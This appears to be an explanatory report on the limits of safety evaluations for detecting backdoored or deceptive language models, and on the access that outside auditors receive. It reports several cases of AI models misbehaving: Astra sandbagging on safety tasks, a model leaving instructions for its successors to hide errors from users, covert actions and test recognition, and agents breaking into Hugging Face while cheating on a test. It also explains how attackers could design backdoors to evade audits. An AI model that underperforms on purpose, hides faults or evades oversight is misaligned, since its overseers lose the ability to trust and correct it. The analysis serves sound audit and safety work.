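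The researchers then gave Astra matched programming tasks, presenting some as safety research and others as work on improving AI capabilities. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme for the safety tasks and about 16% for the capabilities tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, showed essentially no gap. This comparison needed no training and no access to the weights, so outside evaluators could use it too if they had a good idea of which description makes the model hold back. The method wouldn't expose a model that held back equally under both descriptions.

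The reason for the gap is less clear. Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He suggested that Astra finds some safety tasks dubious but doesn't want to refuse them openly. Telling it to be careful widened the gap by half. Most of the gap remained when the researchers removed the attempts in which Astra refused or explicitly decided to withhold help. It shrank substantially only when they removed every attempt whose reasoning included even brief ethical doubt. That fits Williams's explanation, but doubt and poor performance could also occur together because both are more common on certain kinds of task.

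## What can a safety evaluation that finds nothing establish?

How much an evaluator should trust a clean result depends mostly on how often the audit catches planted behaviour when it is there. Suppose a share p of models from some source carry planted behaviour, and an audit catches a share c of those cases and never raises a false alarm. The probability that a model has planted behaviour even though it passed is

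p(1 − c) / (p(1 − c) + 1 − p)

| Catch rate, c | After a clean result, starting from 1% | After a clean result, starting from 20% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% (undetectable) | 1% | 20% |
| 30% | 0.7% | 15% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 2.4% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 0.25% |

These starting points are invented, because nobody knows how common planted behaviour is. False alarms would hardly change the table. If the 90% audit also flagged one in ten models without planted behaviour, a clean result would leave a 0.11% chance of planted behaviour instead of 0.10%. But only about one in twelve flagged models would have planted behaviour.

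The formula should use the audit's catch rate against attackers who know the audit, which researchers seldom measure. Suppose half of all planted behaviour is crude, and the audit catches 90% of it. The other half comes from attackers who designed around the audit, and it catches none of theirs. A clean result then lowers the probability of planted behaviour from 1% to only about 0.55%, and repeating the audit can never bring it below 0.5%. An evaluator who had measured the catch rate only on crude cases would put the probability at 0.1%.

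An attacker who can run the audit privately does even better, because they can test several versions of a backdoored model and submit one that passes. If each version has an independent 90% chance of being caught, an attacker who makes ten has a 65% chance that at least one passes.

### When nobody has attacked the model

Even with no attacker, a developer may doubt a clean result, because a model could learn in training to behave well under test and differently elsewhere. *Deceptive alignment* is the possibility that a model reasons about the objective it is being trained on and performs well unless it sees clues that it has left training. ARC treats this as a special kind of backdoor. The model the developer wanted corresponds to the original model in the runtime-detection game, the deceptive model to the backdoored one, and the clues to the trigger.

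This analogy treats the training process as the attacker. ARC acknowledges that an unconstrained attacker always wins, but that any particular constraint on what training can produce may be unrealistic.

The analogy seems at first to favour the defender. A runtime defender with unlimited computing power wins if the changed answers are rare enough for the size of the network. ARC assumes that developers train on data in proportion to the number of parameters. A model with a billion parameters might then be trained on a billion examples, and a clue present in one example in a million would turn up about a thousand times. Training would probably correct bad behaviour triggered by that clue, so any that survives should depend on clues rare enough for the theorem to apply.

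The defender's winning strategy relies on the trigger being random, but a deceptive model would respond to situations it had reasoned about. The strategy also involves training new models on the suspect's answers, and ARC thinks these models could become deceptive for the same reasons the suspect did. Methods that favour simpler or more "normal" models may not help either, since deception might follow from a general way of pursuing goals.

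The theorems that favour attackers also apply poorly to models produced by ordinary training. ARC thinks such training is rather unlikely to produce anything as precise as an obfuscated circuit with a punctured key. ARC still takes obfuscation seriously as a practical problem, because people already find most trained networks very hard to understand.

The developer also has the full training record, which ARC suggests might help even against obfuscation. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports an example of what such a record can contain: OpenAI found that during training GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. Tests of the finished model alone could easily have missed this.

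Test results are harder to interpret if models recognise tests. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) measured how often models took "covert actions", meaning that they deliberately withheld or distorted information relevant to their task. Training against these actions reduced the rate from 13% to 0.4% in OpenAI's o3 model, and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. OpenAI warned that models' growing ability to recognise evaluations may have confounded the results. Some of the drop could have occurred because the models got better at recognising the test, in which case the test also became worse at detecting the covert actions that remained.

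Evidence from ordinary use helps because a model that misbehaves outside training should do so in real work. If it misbehaved in one session in a million and monitors noticed half of those cases, the chance of their noticing nothing in ten million sessions would be under 1%. But the same clean record would be almost no evidence against a backdoor whose owner hasn't used it yet, and little evidence against a model that was waiting for a rare opportunity.

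### When an outsider has poisoned the data

Someone who plants poisoned web pages can't control what the developer later shows an evaluator. The developer also wants to find the backdoor, and can give the evaluator the data, the weights and earlier versions of the model. The attacker has to commit to the poison before the model exists, so they can't keep submitting new versions until one passes. No known poisoning attack has cryptographic protection, either. Catch rates from auditing games are therefore a better guide to this kind of attack than to one by the developer, provided that the behaviours planted in the games resemble those outsiders would plant.

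An evaluator can also combine checks that fail for different reasons. Suppose an audit of the finished model misses 70% of backdoors, a screen of the training data misses half, and the misses are unrelated. Together they miss 35%, so if a model passes both, a 1% probability that it has a backdoor falls to about 0.35%. The misses might well be unrelated, because poisoned data that looks innocent can pass the screen and still produce behaviour that the audit detects. A second black-box audit would probably add less, since if one set of prompts fails to activate a trigger, another set is likely to fail too.

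Casper and colleagues recommend access to training data partly because it helps auditors investigate poisoning. They cite audits of widely used datasets that found hateful, sexual and child-abuse-related material that people had previously overlooked. These findings support reading the data, but they also suggest that auditors could miss a carefully written poisoned document, which is presumably harder to recognise than such material.

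### When the evaluator can't trust the developer

A dishonest developer controls everything the cryptographic constructions require. If one-way functions exist, an evaluator who can only send prompts has practically no chance of detecting the signature backdoor. A clean result therefore leaves the evaluator's estimate of the probability of a backdoor practically unchanged, and that estimate may start well above 1% for a supplier already under suspicion.

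Once the evaluator can see the weights, the theorems no longer guarantee that a backdoor in an ordinary large language model will stay undetected. However, no published audit has shown a high detection rate for backdoors hidden by a skilled developer.

Evidence about training is less useful here because it comes from the developer, who is under suspicion. The developer could leave poisoned examples out of the data it discloses, or describe a training run that never took place. Cryptographic proofs of training could expose an invented run, but they wouldn't show that the data was safe.

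In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four "AI Assurance Levels" that indicate how much an audit has taken on trust. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on information from the company. They can rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level. Brundage and colleagues put the best practice of January 2026 at the lowest level. They recommend the second as a near-term goal for leading developers and judge that the top two are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI developers, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they had little reason to understate what audits can do.

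Testing before release can't certify a model from an untrusted source. It can make a careless attack less likely, and a failed test still counts against the model. But confidence in a model that passes has to rest mainly on something else, such as reasons to trust the supplier or safeguards that would limit any damage.

If the suspect is one employee, the evaluator is in a better position because the rest of the company can help. Colleagues can check who changed the weights and when, and may remember something odd about a training run. This helps only if the evaluator can talk to staff freely and see records that the suspect couldn't alter.

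### How much access an evaluator needs

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit. Auditors have far too many possible inputs to test, so they must guess which ones matter, and they guess badly when looking for problems that ordinary test sets miss, including backdoors. They also can't test the model separately from any filters around it. A developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

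Auditors with white-box access can search for bad inputs much more efficiently, by calculating how each change to an input affects the output. They can also change the model's internal activity directly, which sometimes reveals failures that are hard to trigger with any input. According to Casper and colleagues, researchers found some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by running white-box searches on openly available models and then trying the results on the two closed models.

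White-box access can also give positive evidence that a behaviour is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users according to their politics. With prompts alone, an auditor can only collect examples of the model not doing this. If no classifier could identify a user's politics from the model's internal activity, that would be stronger evidence, because the model would lack the information it needed to tailor its flattery. This kind of test is harder to apply to a backdoor, because the auditor has to know which information the trigger depends on.

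*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favourable to black-box access, arguing that it should be the minimum for an informative audit. This doesn't contradict Casper and colleagues, because the minimum may not be sufficient. Among the advantages it cites, auditors can easily query a system many times, whatever its design, and the developer takes fewer risks than with deeper access. The results also reflect how the system would behave in practice. But this is less reliable for a system with hidden behaviour, because the auditor's prompts may never trigger that behaviour.

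Developers have several reasons to limit auditors' access. Casper and colleagues mention the risk that auditors leak trade secrets or a model that others could misuse. A thorough audit could also reveal poor performance or careless risk management, which could harm the company's reputation and expose it to legal liability. The public should share only the worry about leaks, a risk that Casper and colleagues think developers can manage.

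A developer can let auditors run any analysis they like through an interface that never releases the weights. This protects an honest developer well, but a suspicious evaluator would still have to trust that the interface connects to the model under audit and not to a clean copy. The developer can also bring auditors to a secure room at the company. Casper and colleagues compare this with inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear facilities.

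### What evaluators receive now

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to bring independent evaluators into their companies and give them the same kind of access as employees. Both had agreements in place by mid-November.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR goes furthest. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute publicly without revealing what they cover.

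OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes them but argues that they fall well short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
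| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months; agreed claims, models and periods; approved staff only |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | In the first phase, that run only |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results on internal-only models |
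| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internals of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

METR's access excludes model architecture and customer data. A backdoor's signature checker is an addition to the architecture, so an evaluator who can't study the architecture may be unable to notice even a plainly written one. Without customer data, METR also can't search real traffic for triggers. Anthropic has ordinary commercial and privacy reasons for both exclusions, and METR's access may still be the best any outside evaluator has had. But it is better suited to investigating an honest developer's models than to finding something the developer wants to hide.

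OpenAI's assessors can receive training data, source code and intermediate versions of models, depending on what each evaluation requires. UA.News reports that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical feasibility, security or intellectual property, but not because the information is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

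Critics have focused on contact with staff. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list. Having to ask first would seriously hinder an assessor trying to discover whether an insider had tampered with a model.

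The companies also choose their evaluators. Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluation work, according to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

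#### What Illinois will require

These arrangements are voluntary. Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers, through the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). Annual audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, auditors must get all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of the documents that the Act requires developers to publish. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result.

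The auditor's job, however, is to check whether the developer has complied with the Act and to assess its internal controls for compliance, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Act requires a published framework covering matters such as catastrophic risk, cybersecurity and the company's own use of its models. A developer could follow its framework and still have a backdoored model. The auditor's access could extend to weights or training records if checking compliance required them, but the audit isn't a search for hidden behaviour.

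The public may also learn little from the audits. DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted reports, though developers must keep them while they deploy a frontier model and for five years afterwards.

### Building a case from several kinds of evidence

Developers generally do not claim that outside tests certify a model. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes such evaluations as providing "additional evidence" for claims about abilities and safeguards. The limits OpenAI has named include models that recognise tests and, in the GPT-6 Astra system card, covert sandbagging that the company would probably miss. Both concern what a model might do by itself rather than backdoors that somebody has planted.

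Apollo's assessment at OpenAI has the same focus. It will examine four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. This is a sensible way to build confidence in an honest developer's model, because evidence for one claim may reveal a problem that another misses. If a model recognises tests, for instance, the records of training and internal use may still expose it. But all four claims could be true of a model with a backdoor planted through data poisoning that nobody had yet triggered.

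Anthropic used a similar mix of evidence in its 2025 pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR, which reviewed the report, lists test results, an alignment audit and observations of deployed models, along with information about safeguards and the models' similarity to earlier ones. The report also included trials on model organisms.

Trials on model organisms help estimate the catch rate, and a model's similarity to well-studied predecessors may justify a lower starting probability of hidden behaviour. Safeguards reduce the harm if the clean result is wrong, without changing that probability. Together, these kinds of evidence can justify more confidence than any test result could, if the evaluator has good reason to believe the developer's account.

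Someone still has to check the reasoning behind a safety conclusion. METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on the danger that AI systems might automate AI research, and judged that the evidence didn't adequately support the conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR objected to the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions, and said it provided little evidence about the overall risk. An argument that a model has no backdoor could have similar weaknesses, though this dispute wasn't about hidden behaviour, and a reader who saw only the conclusion wouldn't know about them.

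Evidence from a model's use depends on monitors that work. METR staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems in early 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at OpenAI, reported in October, also found new vulnerabilities. A clean monitoring record should therefore count for less until the developer has fixed them and someone has tested the monitors again.

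A sound conclusion can also go out of date. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside teams test early versions of its models before release, but developers may keep training a model after such a test, and an insider could tamper with it. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make parts of an audit misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding and automatically withdraw the finding when one of them no longer holds. For a backdoor audit, one such assumption would be that the weights in use are exactly those the auditors examined.
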